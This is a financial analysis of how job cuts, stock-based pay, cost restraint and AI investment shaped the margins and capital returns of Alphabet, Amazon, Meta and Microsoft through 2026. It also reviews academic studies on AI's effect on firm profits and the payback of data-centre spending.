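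Amazon's later cuts may have accounted for a larger share of the change in its margin. Cutting 30,000 office jobs would save $1.5 billion to $3.0 billion a quarter, or 0.7% to 1.5% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Excluding unusual charges, Amazon's operating margin rose by about 1.9 percentage points over the year to that quarter, so the cuts could account for 40% to 80% of the rise. The lower end seems more likely, because some of the jobs were in countries with lower pay and Amazon continued to hire for AI and other priorities.

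### Higher pay for the people who stayed

Competition for AI specialists has pushed labour costs up, most clearly at Meta. Meta reported that its expense for paying employees in shares rose 22%, from $16.7 billion in 2024 to $20.4 billion in 2025, while headcount rose 6%. In the first quarter of 2026, the expense was $6.0 billion, up 45% from a year earlier, although headcount had grown only 1%.

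At an annual rate, the first-quarter increase is $7.5 billion, close to the highest estimate of what Meta saved by cutting 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023. Not all of the increase went to AI researchers, since most of Meta's office staff receive shares. But it is consistent with Meta's forecast that specialist pay would raise its 2026 costs.

Microsoft's stock-based pay grew by only 5% between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Amazon's fell by $3.3 billion, or 14%, over the twelve months to September 2025, before the October job cuts. That decline would have raised Amazon's operating income by about as much as cutting 11,000 jobs that each cost $300,000 a year, unless Amazon raised cash pay to compensate.

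Microsoft has also spent some of its savings on research. Its operating expenses, which cover research, sales and administration, grew by $1.5 billion, or 9%, in January to March 2026. Microsoft attributed the increase mainly to computing for research, AI talent and data. A company's research costs can therefore rise even when it employs fewer people in total.

### How Microsoft's margin rose in the latest quarter

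Microsoft's operating margin rose from 48.9% in July to September 2025 to 49.8% a year later, although its gross margin fell. A margin bridge divides such a change into its parts:

operating margin = gross margin − operating expenses as a share of revenue

Microsoft's release for the 2025 quarter gives every figure needed. For the 2026 quarter, revenue was $92.28 billion and operating income was $45.92 billion. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, reports that operating expenses grew 6%, which puts them at about $16.6 billion. Adding them to operating income gives a gross margin of about $62.5 billion.

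| | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 | Effect on operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 69.0% | 67.8% | −1.3 points |
| Operating expenses | 20.2% | 18.0% | +2.2 points |
| Operating margin | 48.9% | 49.8% | +0.9 points |

The small mismatches come from rounding. The 6% growth figure is also rounded, so each of the two effects could be off by about 0.1 points. Gross margin fell mainly because Azure grew faster than Microsoft's more profitable software. Operating expenses still rose by about $0.9 billion, but revenue grew three times as fast in percentage terms.

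If Microsoft's operating expenses had stayed at 20.2% of revenue, they would have been $2.0 billion higher. The company employed about 5,000 fewer people in June 2026 than a year earlier, which would save $250 million to $500 million a quarter. The reduction in headcount therefore explains at most a quarter of the $2.0 billion, and probably less, because some of those employees ran data centres or supported customers, and their pay counts as a cost of revenue. The rest came from keeping hiring, marketing and other expenses growing more slowly than revenue.

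Microsoft spent $5.7 billion on sales and marketing in July to September 2024 and the same amount a year later, while revenue grew 18%. The flat spending added 1.4 percentage points to the operating margin, more than half of the total contribution from operating expenses over that year.

Another reason for caution is that most of the increase in Microsoft's operating margin came from faster growth in its more profitable division. In the latest quarter, Devices and Consumer, which includes Windows and Xbox, had an operating margin of 35%. The figures imply about 53% for Agents and Infra, which contains Azure and Office. Agents and Infra grew from 79% of revenue to 83%, which by itself would have raised the company's margin by about 0.7 points. Restraint on operating expenses still mattered, because it kept the operating margin of Agents and Infra almost steady while its gross margin fell.

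This restraint may not be enough to raise the margin again in the October to December quarter. Microsoft expects operating expenses to grow 9%, but the cost of revenue to grow 26% to 27%. The midpoints of its forecasts imply an operating margin of about 47%, slightly lower than a year earlier.

Microsoft's exit offer will have little effect on profit unless many people accept it. If 5% of the 60,000 eligible employees leave, and each costs $300,000 a year, Microsoft would save about $0.9 billion a year, or roughly 0.2 points of margin. If 15% leave, it would save $2.7 billion, or 0.7 points. The severance expense would come before the savings, because US accounting rules generally require a company to record the cost of a voluntary exit when the employee accepts.

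### Did AI do the work?

Some executives have said that AI lets them employ fewer people. In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected generative AI to shrink the company's office workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts that October, its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, also cited AI as a reason to have fewer layers of management. Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He blamed the layers that had built up as Amazon grew, and said the company needed to work faster.

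Jassy's retreat from crediting AI is strong evidence about the October cuts, because Amazon sells AI services and a claim that they had replaced thousands of its own staff would have been good advertising. It is weaker evidence about 2026, since AI programming tools improved quickly after he spoke.

AI saves labour in some jobs. Microsoft's sales chief, Judson Althoff, told employees in 2025 that AI had saved more than $500 million in the company's call centres over a year, but $500 million was only 0.4% of Microsoft's operating income in fiscal 2025. Meta reported in January 2026 that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of AI coding tools. Such a gain can lead a company to cut engineers or to build more software, and Meta's headcount grew 6% in 2025.

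Official layoff notices give some evidence that does not depend on what executives tell investors. Engineers held nearly 40% of the more than 4,700 jobs in the notices that Amazon filed in four states after its October announcement. Engineers make up a large part of Amazon's office staff, so a general cut would also have affected many of them, and their share of the losses does not by itself show that AI replaced programmers. New York State has asked employers since March 2025 whether automation contributed to their layoffs. Amazon did not tick that box, but employers have little reason to volunteer such an answer.

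Many of the 4,800 jobs Microsoft cut in July 2026 were at Xbox, where revenue fell 2% in the following quarter. A company would probably cut jobs in a shrinking business with or without AI. The October offer excludes some engineering, sales and marketing teams, which suggests that Microsoft still wants to keep many of the people whose work AI tools could help with.

### Did the cuts pay for data centres?

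The savings from job cuts are far too small to pay for AI infrastructure, although news reports often connect the two and the timing fits. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*, describes Microsoft trimming costs while it spends billions on data centres. At $300,000 per employee, Microsoft's reduction of 5,000 employees saves about $1.5 billion a year, enough for about three days of its planned 2026 capital expenditure. Amazon's 30,000 cuts would save about $9 billion, or 4% of its planned capital expenditure.

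The connection is more plausible for profit than for cash. Depreciation lags spending, so a much smaller saving can protect the margin for a while, though it covers only part of the new expense. Microsoft's depreciation, amortisation and similar costs rose by $5.7 billion from the July to September quarter of 2024 to the same quarter of 2025. Its smaller workforce would have saved $250 million to $500 million a quarter, less than a tenth of that increase.

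Microsoft denies that its latest buyout offer is meant to reduce headcount. The company says it wants to put "the right talent in the right places", and outside economists largely agree, according to John (2026), in *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers*. A company can change its mix of skills and reduce headcount at the same time. It can replace people whose skills it needs less with a smaller number of expensive AI specialists, and keep its wage bill under control while its equipment costs rise.

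### Did managers use AI as an excuse?

Amazon had been trying to remove managers before it connected job cuts with AI. In September 2024, Jassy told each part of the company to raise the ratio of other staff to managers by at least 15% within about six months. When Microsoft cut 6,000 jobs in May 2025, it also said it wanted fewer layers of management. Meta had done the same in 2023. The companies therefore had a reason other than AI to cut jobs.

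This history does not prove that AI was a pretext. Jassy withdrew the AI explanation within days, which he would have had little reason to do if he wanted to hide ordinary cost-cutting behind it. For Amazon's 2025 cuts, the evidence points mainly to management layers and earlier over-hiring. At Microsoft, protecting margins from rising infrastructure costs probably mattered too, and the Xbox cuts followed weak sales. AI may have played a larger part in the 2026 decisions, especially those not to hire, but we cannot tell from headcounts and severance charges which jobs a company would have filled without AI.

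## Can the effect of AI be separated from everything else?

The effect of AI can be only partly separated from everything else. About a sixth of the rise in the four companies' operating income between 2022 and 2025 only reversed their 2022 decline, and their filings allow rough estimates of the effects of inflation, interest and the dollar. At Amazon, the stores accounted for two-thirds of the rise and AWS for one-third. But any estimate of what the companies would have earned without generative AI depends on assumptions that nobody can check, and academic studies have so far looked mostly at other kinds of company.

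### The missing comparison

The effect of AI on a company's profit is its actual profit minus what it would have earned if generative AI had not arrived. Amazon's operating income was $80.0 billion in 2025. If it would otherwise have been $70 billion, AI added $10 billion, but if it would have been $85 billion, AI cost Amazon $5 billion. Amazon's accounts would be the same in both cases because they report only actual profit.

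Economists often address this problem with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose 100 retailers start using a new tool and their average margin rises from 10% to 13%, while the average margin of 100 similar retailers without the tool rises from 10% to 12%. The first group's margin would probably have risen two points anyway, so the estimated effect of the tool is one percentage point. This estimate is right only if both groups' average margins would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

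The method is weak for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft because generative AI affected all four at once, and no company of similar size and business was unaffected. Even companies that build no AI infrastructure feel the effects of the boom through their suppliers, customers and competitors. The starting date is also unclear, because capital spending at most of the four began to rise sharply more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

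With so few companies, even a clear difference could be due to chance. Suppose Apple is the only comparison company, and its margin rose less than those of the other four. Even if AI had no effect, there would be a one-in-five chance of Apple coming last. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in twenty.

### Apple as a rough comparison

Apple's capital expenditure was only about 3% of its revenue in fiscal 2025. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes Apple as the exception among the "Magnificent Seven" large technology stocks because its spending did not jump as theirs did. The table compares Apple's operating margin, from its annual reports, with the combined margin of the four companies. Apple's fiscal years end in September.

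| | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 | Change since 2021 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies combined | 21.7% | 17.9% | 26.3% | +4.5 points | +8.3 points |
| Apple | 29.8% | 30.3% | 32.0% | +2.2 points | +1.7 points |
| Difference | | | | 2.3 points | 6.6 points |

If Apple were a good stand-in for a world without generative AI, the last row would be AI's effect on the margin. That effect would be worth about $37 billion of operating income in 2025 if the comparison starts in 2021, and nearly three times as much, $106 billion, if it starts in 2022.

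The 2022 column also shows that Apple is a poor comparison. From 2021 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release, the four companies' margin fell by 3.8 points while Apple's rose by 0.5. Since the margins were not moving in parallel then, there is little reason to think they would have done so afterwards without AI. Apple's profits depend heavily on each year's iPhone sales, and it did not have a retail business with too many warehouses or an advertising business in a slump.

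AI affects Apple's profits too. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine on iPhones, so if AI raises Google's search revenue, some of the gain may reach Apple. But the data-centre boom has also pushed up the price of memory chips, which Apple buys. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### Recovery from 2022

The next table shows how much of each company's growth since 2022 only restored its 2021 operating income. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

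| Company | Fall, 2021 to 2022 | Rise, 2022 to 2025 | Share of rise that regained the 2021 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 3.9 | 54.2 | 7% |
| Amazon | 12.6 | 67.7 | 19% |
| Meta | 17.9 | 54.4 | 33% |
| Microsoft (to June) | none | 45.1 | 0% |
| Total | 34.4 | 221.4 | 16% |

These shares could be too high as estimates of recovery, because the pandemic had raised demand for online shopping, advertising and cloud services in 2021, so profits that year were not normal either. They could also be too low, because some costs the companies took on during the pandemic were still too high in 2021, and removing them later could lift profits above the 2021 level even without AI.

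Meta's advertising business recovered strongly in 2023. The company's revenue fell from $117.9 billion in 2021 to $116.6 billion in 2022, then rose to $134.9 billion in 2023. If revenue had grown at a steady rate from 2021 to 2023, it would have been about $126 billion in 2022, $9.5 billion more than it was. By this measure, about half of the $18.3 billion increase in 2023 was a rebound. Better ranking models may have contributed to it, but LLMs had barely entered Meta's ad business by then.

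The same calculation shows no revenue dip at Alphabet. Steady growth would have given it revenue of $281 billion in 2022, slightly less than the $283 billion it reported. Its operating income fell that year because costs grew faster than revenue, so the later improvement came more from cost control than from a recovery in advertising. Layoffs, slower hiring and longer assumed server lives all held down costs.

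### Inflation

Inflation raises both prices and costs. US consumer prices rose by about 10% between 2022 and 2025. If the four companies' operating income had only kept pace with prices, it would have risen by about $20 billion, which is 9% of the actual increase. This part of the rise does not make the companies more profitable in real terms, and it leaves their margins unchanged.

Amazon's margins fell in 2022 partly because its fulfilment costs grew faster than its sales. Amazon reported that spending on fulfilment, which is mainly warehouse work, rose by 12% that year to $84.3 billion, while sales in its stores rose by only 6%. Fulfilment spending grew from 18.4% of store sales to 19.4%. The extra percentage point cost $4.3 billion, about a quarter of the fall in the stores' operating income. Higher wages and spare warehouse space left over from the pandemic both contributed to the increase.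 Once sales grew enough to fill that space, the margin could recover without AI.

Energy is harder to separate from AI. High energy prices in 2022 had nothing to do with generative AI, but data centres have since added to the demand for electricity, so part of any increase in the companies' power bills is now a cost of AI.

### Interest and the dollar

Higher interest rates increase what companies earn on cash and, more slowly, what they pay on debt. Amazon's interest income rose from $118 million in the fourth quarter of 2021 to $445 million a year later, while its interest expense rose from $482 million to $694 million, so its net interest cost fell by $115 million. Amazon held $70.0 billion of cash and securities at the end of 2022, so each additional percentage point of interest would earn it $0.7 billion a year before tax. That equals only 1% of the rise in its operating income from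 2022 to 2025, and operating income excludes interest.

The effect is likely to turn negative as the companies borrow more to pay for data centres. The extra interest expense would be a cost of AI, but its size also depends on interest rates, which the companies do not control.

A stronger dollar reduces the dollar value of sales made in other currencies, but it reduces foreign costs as well. Amazon's results for 2022 show how different the two effects can be. Exchange rates reduced its sales by $15.5 billion and increased its operating income by about $0.9 billion:

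| Segment | Effect of exchange rates on 2022 operating income |
|---|---|
| AWS | +$1.4bn |
| North America | +$0.3bn |
| International | −$0.9bn |
| Total | +$0.9bn |

AWS probably gained from a stronger dollar because many of its customers abroad pay in dollars while some of its costs there are in local currency. A weaker dollar would reverse that gain, so it can raise Amazon's reported sales growth while reducing profit at AWS, its most profitable business.

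Exchange rates have had less effect on recent results. They reduced Amazon's sales by $0.9 billion, or less than half a percent, in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet reported revenue growth of 16% in the third quarter of 2025, or 15% at constant exchange rates.

### The 2025 tax law

The July 2025 tax law affects cash flow much more than profit. It lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of eligible equipment and of research done in the United States.

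A company that buys $12 billion of servers and pays federal tax at 21% saves $0.42 billion of tax a year if it deducts the cost in equal amounts over six years. If it deducts everything in the first year, it saves $2.52 billion that year and nothing later. The total saving is the same, but the company has $2.1 billion more cash in the first year and pays that much more tax over the next five. Net income does not change, because accountants record the postponed tax as an expense now. The old rules already allowed faster deductions than equal yearly amounts, so the law's actual benefit is smaller than in this example.

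From 2022, an earlier law required companies to spread their deductions for US research over five years. This probably helps explain why Amazon paid $6.0 billion in income taxes that year, up from $3.7 billion, even though it made a pre-tax loss of $5.9 billion. The requirement therefore reduced cash flow in 2022. The 2025 law ended it and also caused Meta's one-off tax charge that year.

Alphabet said that its operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2025 included the effects of the law, but it gave no amount, so an outsider cannot subtract the benefit. Subtracting it would not isolate the effect of AI anyway, because the companies that buy the most servers get the largest deductions, and the benefit therefore comes from both the law and the AI build-out. The recent shortfalls in free cash flow at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta arose despite the deductions.

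None of these estimates can be added to the others without counting some effects twice. Inflation, for example, was one reason for the weak results of 2022, so part of its effect is already in the recovery table.

### Where Amazon's extra profit came from

Amazon reports AWS separately from its stores, which makes it the best case for tracing where the growth came from. The store figures below combine its North America and International segments, which include advertising and subscriptions as well as retail. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and rounding causes small differences.

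| Operating income | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Rise, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 18.5 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 39.8 | 45.6 | 22.8 |
| Stores | 6.3 | −10.6 | 12.2 | 28.8 | 34.4 | 45.0 |
| Total | 24.9 | 12.2 | 36.9 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 67.7 |

AWS supplied 34% of the rise since 2022 and the stores 66%. The stores' share is large mainly because they lost money in 2022. The International segment lost $7.7 billion that year and North America lost $2.8 billion, including most of the $2.7 billion in charges for insurance, write-downs and severance. Measured from 2021, AWS and the stores each supplied about half.

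Half of the stores' improvement came in 2023, when AWS's operating income barely grew and Amazon cut its capital spending. Generative AI is unlikely to have caused such a large change so soon after ChatGPT's release. In early 2023, Jassy instead pointed to progress in lowering the cost of serving store customers.

Recent growth in Amazon's operating income depends more on AWS. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS supplied $6.4 billion of the $10.7 billion increase from a year earlier, or 60%. Amazon reported that the North America segment's operating income rose from $4.8 billion to $8.7 billion, but the year-earlier figure was low partly because of the settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. If we exclude that settlement and the severance costs, and assume that a third of the severance fell on AWS, AWS supplied about 90% of the increase. That share overstates how much the growth depends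 on AWS, because moving Prime Day to the second quarter held back the stores' results in the third.

AI's effect on Amazon's profit could be larger than AWS's share, because Amazon also uses AI in its stores to recommend products, choose ads and run warehouse robots. These include Sparrow, which Amazon introduced in late 2022 and which can recognise and pick up individual products. The resulting profit appears in the store segments. Amazon doesn't publish its advertising profit, so outsiders can't separate it from retail profit, let alone isolate AI's contribution to either.

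The true effect could also be lower. AWS would have grown without generative AI because companies were already moving their computing to the cloud, and most of the jump in its margin in 2024 probably had other causes. AI also adds costs elsewhere in Amazon, such as the computing behind a shopping assistant that earns little so far. If these costs were large enough, AI's total effect on Amazon's profit could be small or negative even though AWS's profit doubled.

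### What would AWS have earned without the boom?

Past growth gives only a rough idea of what might have happened without AI. At constant exchange rates, AWS's sales growth slowed from 40% in the fourth quarter of 2021 to 20% a year later and 13% in the fourth quarter of 2023, when sales were $24.2 billion. The next table projects sales from that quarter to the third quarter of 2026 at three growth rates, then multiplies the gap between projected and actual sales by AWS's latest margin of 38.7%. Amounts are in billions of dollars per quarter.

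| Yearly growth without the AI boom | AWS sales, third quarter of 2026 | Actual sales minus projection | Operating income on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.7 | 18.3 | 7.1 |
| 13% | 33.9 | 12.1 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 40.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |

If growth had stayed at 13%, AI would account for about 25% of AWS's $17.8 billion operating income that quarter. With the other two growth rates, the share would be 13% or 40%. All three rates are defensible. Some of the slowdown in 2023 probably came from customers trimming their cloud bills in an uncertain economy, which suggests that growth would have picked up again even without AI. But growth also tends to slow as a business gets larger.

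The last column also assumes that AI sales earn the same margin as everything else AWS sells. They could earn less because they need expensive new chips, or more because a shortage of capacity keeps prices high. AWS's margin also varies a lot for other reasons. It fell from 35.3% in the first quarter of 2022 to 24.3% in the fourth, before generative AI could have had much effect. That eleven-point fall is far larger than the four-point rise over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

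### How investors reacted to ChatGPT

Researchers have tried to make up for the lack of a comparison by studying hundreds or thousands of companies at once. Some treat the release of ChatGPT as a sudden event and look at which share prices rose.

In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2024), Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues used a language model to judge which of 19,265 work tasks ChatGPT could help people do more efficiently. They combined the answers with data on the jobs at each listed US company to measure how exposed its workforce was to generative AI. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed those in the least exposed fifth by 0.44 percentage points a day, or almost 5% in total. The result held when they left out the technology sector and when they compared companies within the same industry.

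They then checked whether profits followed, using 22,403 quarterly results from early 2022 to the third quarter of 2024. They measured profitability as revenue minus the cost of goods sold, divided by total assets, which differs from gross margin. This measure rose by 0.13 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, a typical difference between companies. For a company with Amazon's assets of $462.7 billion at the end of 2022, that would be about $0.6 billion a quarter.

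This is some of the better evidence that generative AI can raise profits, but it concerns companies that save on office work. Eisfeldt and colleagues found no significant change in revenue linked to exposure, and they attribute the gains to technology replacing labour. The four companies' main gains and costs come from selling AI, putting it in their products and building data centres, and a measure based on their employees' tasks leaves most of that out. The study also uses gross profit, which is calculated before most research spending is deducted.

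### What earlier AI did for companies

Studies of AI use before ChatGPT cover a longer period, which helps because investments can take years to pay off. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) uses CVs and job advertisements to measure how many AI specialists US companies employed between 2010 and 2018. Its main sample of 1,993 listed companies excludes the technology sector. A one-standard-deviation larger increase in the share of AI workers was associated with additional growth of 19.5% in sales and 18.1% in employment over the eight years.

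Companies might hire more AI specialists because they are growing fast, rather than grow fast because of AI. To test this, Babina and colleagues used the fact that some companies had long recruited from universities strong in AI research. Those companies could hire specialists more easily once demand for them rose sharply, for reasons that had little to do with their own growth. They still found that AI hiring was linked to faster growth.

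Sales per worker and productivity did not change, however. The companies grew by offering more products, and their costs grew too. AI can therefore increase a company's profit in dollars without increasing its margin. The gains took two or three years to appear and were larger at companies that were already large.

Morse and Nain (2026) likewise found that output and profits grew faster at companies whose own innovations draw on AI, and that these companies needed more capital to support that growth. The four companies show a similar pattern, though their investment is much larger.

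*AI, Productivity, Innovation* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) makes a stronger comparison. It groups companies by the year they adopted AI and compares each group with companies that had not adopted it, from five years before adoption to five years after. It also gives fictitious adoption dates to companies that never adopted AI, to check that the method does not find effects where none exist. Both steps need a large group of non-adopters, and no such group exists among the largest technology companies. The study is about productivity and innovation and does not estimate an effect on margins.

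### Studies of generative AI and margins

Research on margins since ChatGPT gives mixed results. Yu and colleagues studied 510 companies that were in the S&P 500 between 2016 and 2025. They used a language model to score each company's AI adoption from 1 (no evidence of use) to 5 (central to the business), based on what the company wrote about AI in its annual reports. In the technology sector, the average net margin was 14.4% at a score of 1, 12.4% at 3 and 17.4% at 5.

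One study describes a J-curve in which profitability falls while a company is adapting to a technology and rises once the technology is deeply embedded. Across its whole sample, the study found no link between AI adoption and either revenue per employee or capital spending. It also states that its results do not show cause and effect.

There are three reasons to be careful with the J-curve. The definition of a score of 5 includes AI being central to a company's financial performance, so a profitable company may score higher partly because it is profitable. Net margin also includes gains on stakes in AI companies. All four companies have had the top score since 2023, so the study cannot compare stronger and weaker adoption among them from that year on.

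Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* describes other research, which compared public signs of AI adoption with company results. Companies that described their use of AI in detail tended to have faster revenue growth, but none of the signs was associated with a significant change in operating margin. This result may differ from that of Yu and colleagues partly because operating margin excludes investment gains.

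Another problem with comparing adopters to other companies is that adopters were different to begin with. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use, found that the earliest adopters among listed US companies were larger and more highly valued than average. Such companies would probably have done well without ChatGPT.

Comparing companies that use AI with those that don't can be misleading, as a study of banks shows. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) covers 809 US financial institutions and finds that banks using generative AI perform better than others. But compared with a weighted mix of similar banks that had not adopted it, adopters' return on equity (net income divided by the shareholders' money in the business) falls by 4.28 percentage points after adoption. Both results can be true, because strong banks may be the ones that can afford to adopt AI.

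It is hard to believe that AI alone caused a fall that large, since US banks typically earn a return of little more than 10%. Interest rates rose sharply and several regional banks failed during the same period, and these shocks may have affected the comparison banks differently. Still, some fall is plausible, since the costs of AI come before its benefits.

Executives report modest effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that US executives were more positive. They reported gains mainly from new products and higher demand, not from lower costs, but the measured gains were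 smaller than they perceived.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that conclusions can depend on whether the data measure if a firm invents AI, uses it, buys it from outside or is seen by investors as an AI company. All four apply to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so a single adoption score mixes effects that may have opposite signs.

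None of these studies isolates AI's effect on the profits of the four companies. Most describe businesses that use AI, while a large part of these companies' results depends on supplying it. Amazon's earnings from an AI service can be large even if customers save little by using it, and vice versa.

### What experiments can show

Randomised experiments supply the missing comparison, at least for a single feature. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports a series of them at a large cross-border online retail platform with millions of users and products. The platform randomly assigned cases to either generative AI or its usual methods. The effect on sales ranged from nothing detectable to an increase of 16.3%, depending on how much the AI improved on those methods.

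These results show more convincingly than any of the comparisons between companies that generative AI caused some of the additional sales. However, they are short-term and cover only particular tasks. If a tool raises sales by 16.3% in a part of a platform that brings in 5% of revenue, total revenue rises by only about 0.8%, and by less if customers would otherwise have bought something else on the same site.

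Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft could estimate AI's effect on their profits much more accurately than outsiders can, by combining their own experiments with internal cost records. But an experiment that turns off an AI feature for some users would not show how the whole company would perform without AI. The company pays to develop the model whether or not those users have the feature, and rivals offer AI to both groups. If Google had never added AI answers to Search, it would have saved the computing cost, but it might also have lost users to ChatGPT. Avoiding that loss is part of AI's effect on Google's profit, and the experiment would not measure it.

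## Will the new infrastructure earn back its cost?

The AI infrastructure that the four companies bought in 2025 will probably earn back its cost if the servers keep earning well for five or six years, but probably not if they earn well for only three. Alphabet and Meta still earn more than 40% a year on all their capital, largely because of advertising, but only about 25% on the capital they added in 2025. Even an investment with a poor return can leave a company better off than not investing, if it would otherwise have lost customers.

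### The average return and the return on new spending

Return on invested capital is a year's after-tax operating income divided by the money invested in the business. That money is shareholders' equity plus debt, minus cash and holdings of other companies' securities. An investment is worthwhile if it returns more than the cost of capital, which is what shareholders and lenders could expect to earn elsewhere at similar risk.

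A firm's average return on capital can stay high even when its new spending earns a poor return. Suppose a firm earns $20 billion a year on $50 billion of capital, a return of 40%. It then spends $25 billion on data centres that earn $1.25 billion a year, or 5%. The firm's average return is still about 28%, but if its cost of capital is 10%, the data centres earn only half of what they need to cover that cost.

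The next table shows the return, calculated from the annual reports of Alphabet and Meta, with dollar amounts in billions. Capital is the average of the amounts at the start and end of each year. The tax rate is 18% throughout, which keeps one-off tax charges out of the comparison.

| | | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Operating income after tax | 61 | 69 | 92 | 106 |
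| | Invested capital | 112 | 141 | 179 | 234 |
| | Return | 55% | 49% | 52% | 45% |
| Meta | Operating income after tax | 24 | 38 | 57 | 68 |
| | Invested capital | 86 | 101 | 120 | 164 |
| | Return | 28% | 38% | 47% | 42% |

Between 2024 and 2025, Alphabet added $56 billion of capital and $14 billion of after-tax operating income, a return of about 24% on the added capital. The same calculation gives 26% for Meta. Unusual items lowered both returns. Alphabet's would have been about 33% without the European fine and the Waymo pay charge. Meta's would have been about 31% without the $14.3 billion it paid for a stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

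These returns don't isolate AI. Older businesses produced some of the extra income with little new capital, which makes the return on the new spending look higher. But a large part of Alphabet's capital was in assets not yet in use, which earned nothing and so lowered the measured return. Accountants also treat most research and marketing as expenses, not capital, so an established business like Search can show a higher return than any data centre could.

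### How much a data centre has to earn

An investment earns back its cost, including the cost of capital, if it yields this much each year after running costs:

yearly yield = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

K is the amount invested, r is the cost of capital and L is the life of the equipment in years. The same formula gives the yearly payment on a mortgage. At a 10% cost of capital, $100 billion of equipment that lasts three years must yield $40.2 billion a year. In the first year, $10.0 billion of that covers the cost of capital and $30.2 billion recovers part of the investment, leaving $69.8 billion. After the second year $36.6 billion remains, and the third year's yield covers that and the year's cost of capital.

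The table shows the required yearly yield on $100 billion, in billions of dollars.

| Cost of capital | Three-year life | Five-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 38.8 | 25.0 | 21.6 |
| 10% | 40.2 | 26.4 | 23.0 |
| 15% | 43.8 | 29.8 | 26.4 |

The life of the equipment matters much more than the cost of capital. Cutting the life from six years to three raises the required yield by 75%, while increasing the cost of capital from 10% to 15% raises it by only 15%.

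*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is a financial bubble, uses a simpler test. Each year, AI revenue has to cover running costs, an equal share of the capital expenditure, and the cost of capital on the amount not yet recovered. For a $100 billion investment recovered over six years with a 10% cost of capital, the company needs $26.7 billion in the first year, plus running costs. This is more than the $23.0 billion a year required if the investment is recovered through equal annual payments, because the capital charge is highest at the start.

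### One year's spending against the growth in AI revenue

About $262 billion of the four companies' capital expenditure in 2025 went to AI, if spending would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level. Suppose that 60% of this bought servers, as at Alphabet, that the assets bought with the rest last 30 years, and that the cost of capital is 10%. Suppose also that running costs are 40% of revenue, which is roughly the share at AWS, excluding depreciation. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

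| Server life | Required yield after running costs | Required revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | 47 | 79 |
| Five years | 53 | 88 |
| Three years | 74 | 124 |

The companies disclose only part of the revenue needed for a comparison. Microsoft's AI revenue run rate was $37 billion in early 2026, up about $20 billion from a year earlier. Jassy put the AI run rate at AWS above $25 billion in July, according to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the earnings call. That rate had at least doubled in a year, so it rose by at least $12.5 billion. Newer AI may have added around $8 billion a year to Meta's advertising revenue, judging by how much faster that revenue has grown since 2024. These three increases total about $41 billion.

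Alphabet does not report its AI revenue, but Google Cloud's total revenue grew by about $62 billion at an annual rate over the year to the third quarter of 2026. If servers last six years, the four companies need $79 billion in additional AI revenue, which they would reach if AI produced 61% of Google Cloud's growth. If servers last five years, AI would have to produce 76% of that growth. If servers last three years, the companies would fall about $21 billion short even if AI produced all of it.

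Since AI drove most of Google Cloud's recent growth, 61% is plausible and 76% is possible. The comparison is rough because equipment bought in 2024 and early 2026 also produced some of this revenue. AI revenue at Microsoft and AWS has probably grown since those figures, which would help them earn back the cost of their infrastructure. But running costs may be higher when a cloud company pays another firm for the model it sells.

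The 2026 spending will be harder to earn back. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) puts the AI share of large cloud companies' capital expenditure at about 75%. At that share, the four companies plan to spend about $550 billion on AI. To earn that back, they would need roughly $165 billion in additional revenue each year if the servers last six years, or $260 billion if they last three.

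### The sceptical case

Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) that an AI chip stops earning a return on the money invested in it long before it breaks. He thinks three years is a more realistic estimate of its useful life. The rent for an Nvidia H100 chip peaked near $8 an hour in 2024, then fell below $3 by late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026.

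To calculate a chip's profit, Brightman takes its rental income, assuming that customers rent it 60% of the time, and subtracts running costs, depreciation over five years and an 8% charge for capital. According to *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year, 137% of the capital still invested in it. In its fourth year it lost more than $4,400, although the rent still covered its running costs.

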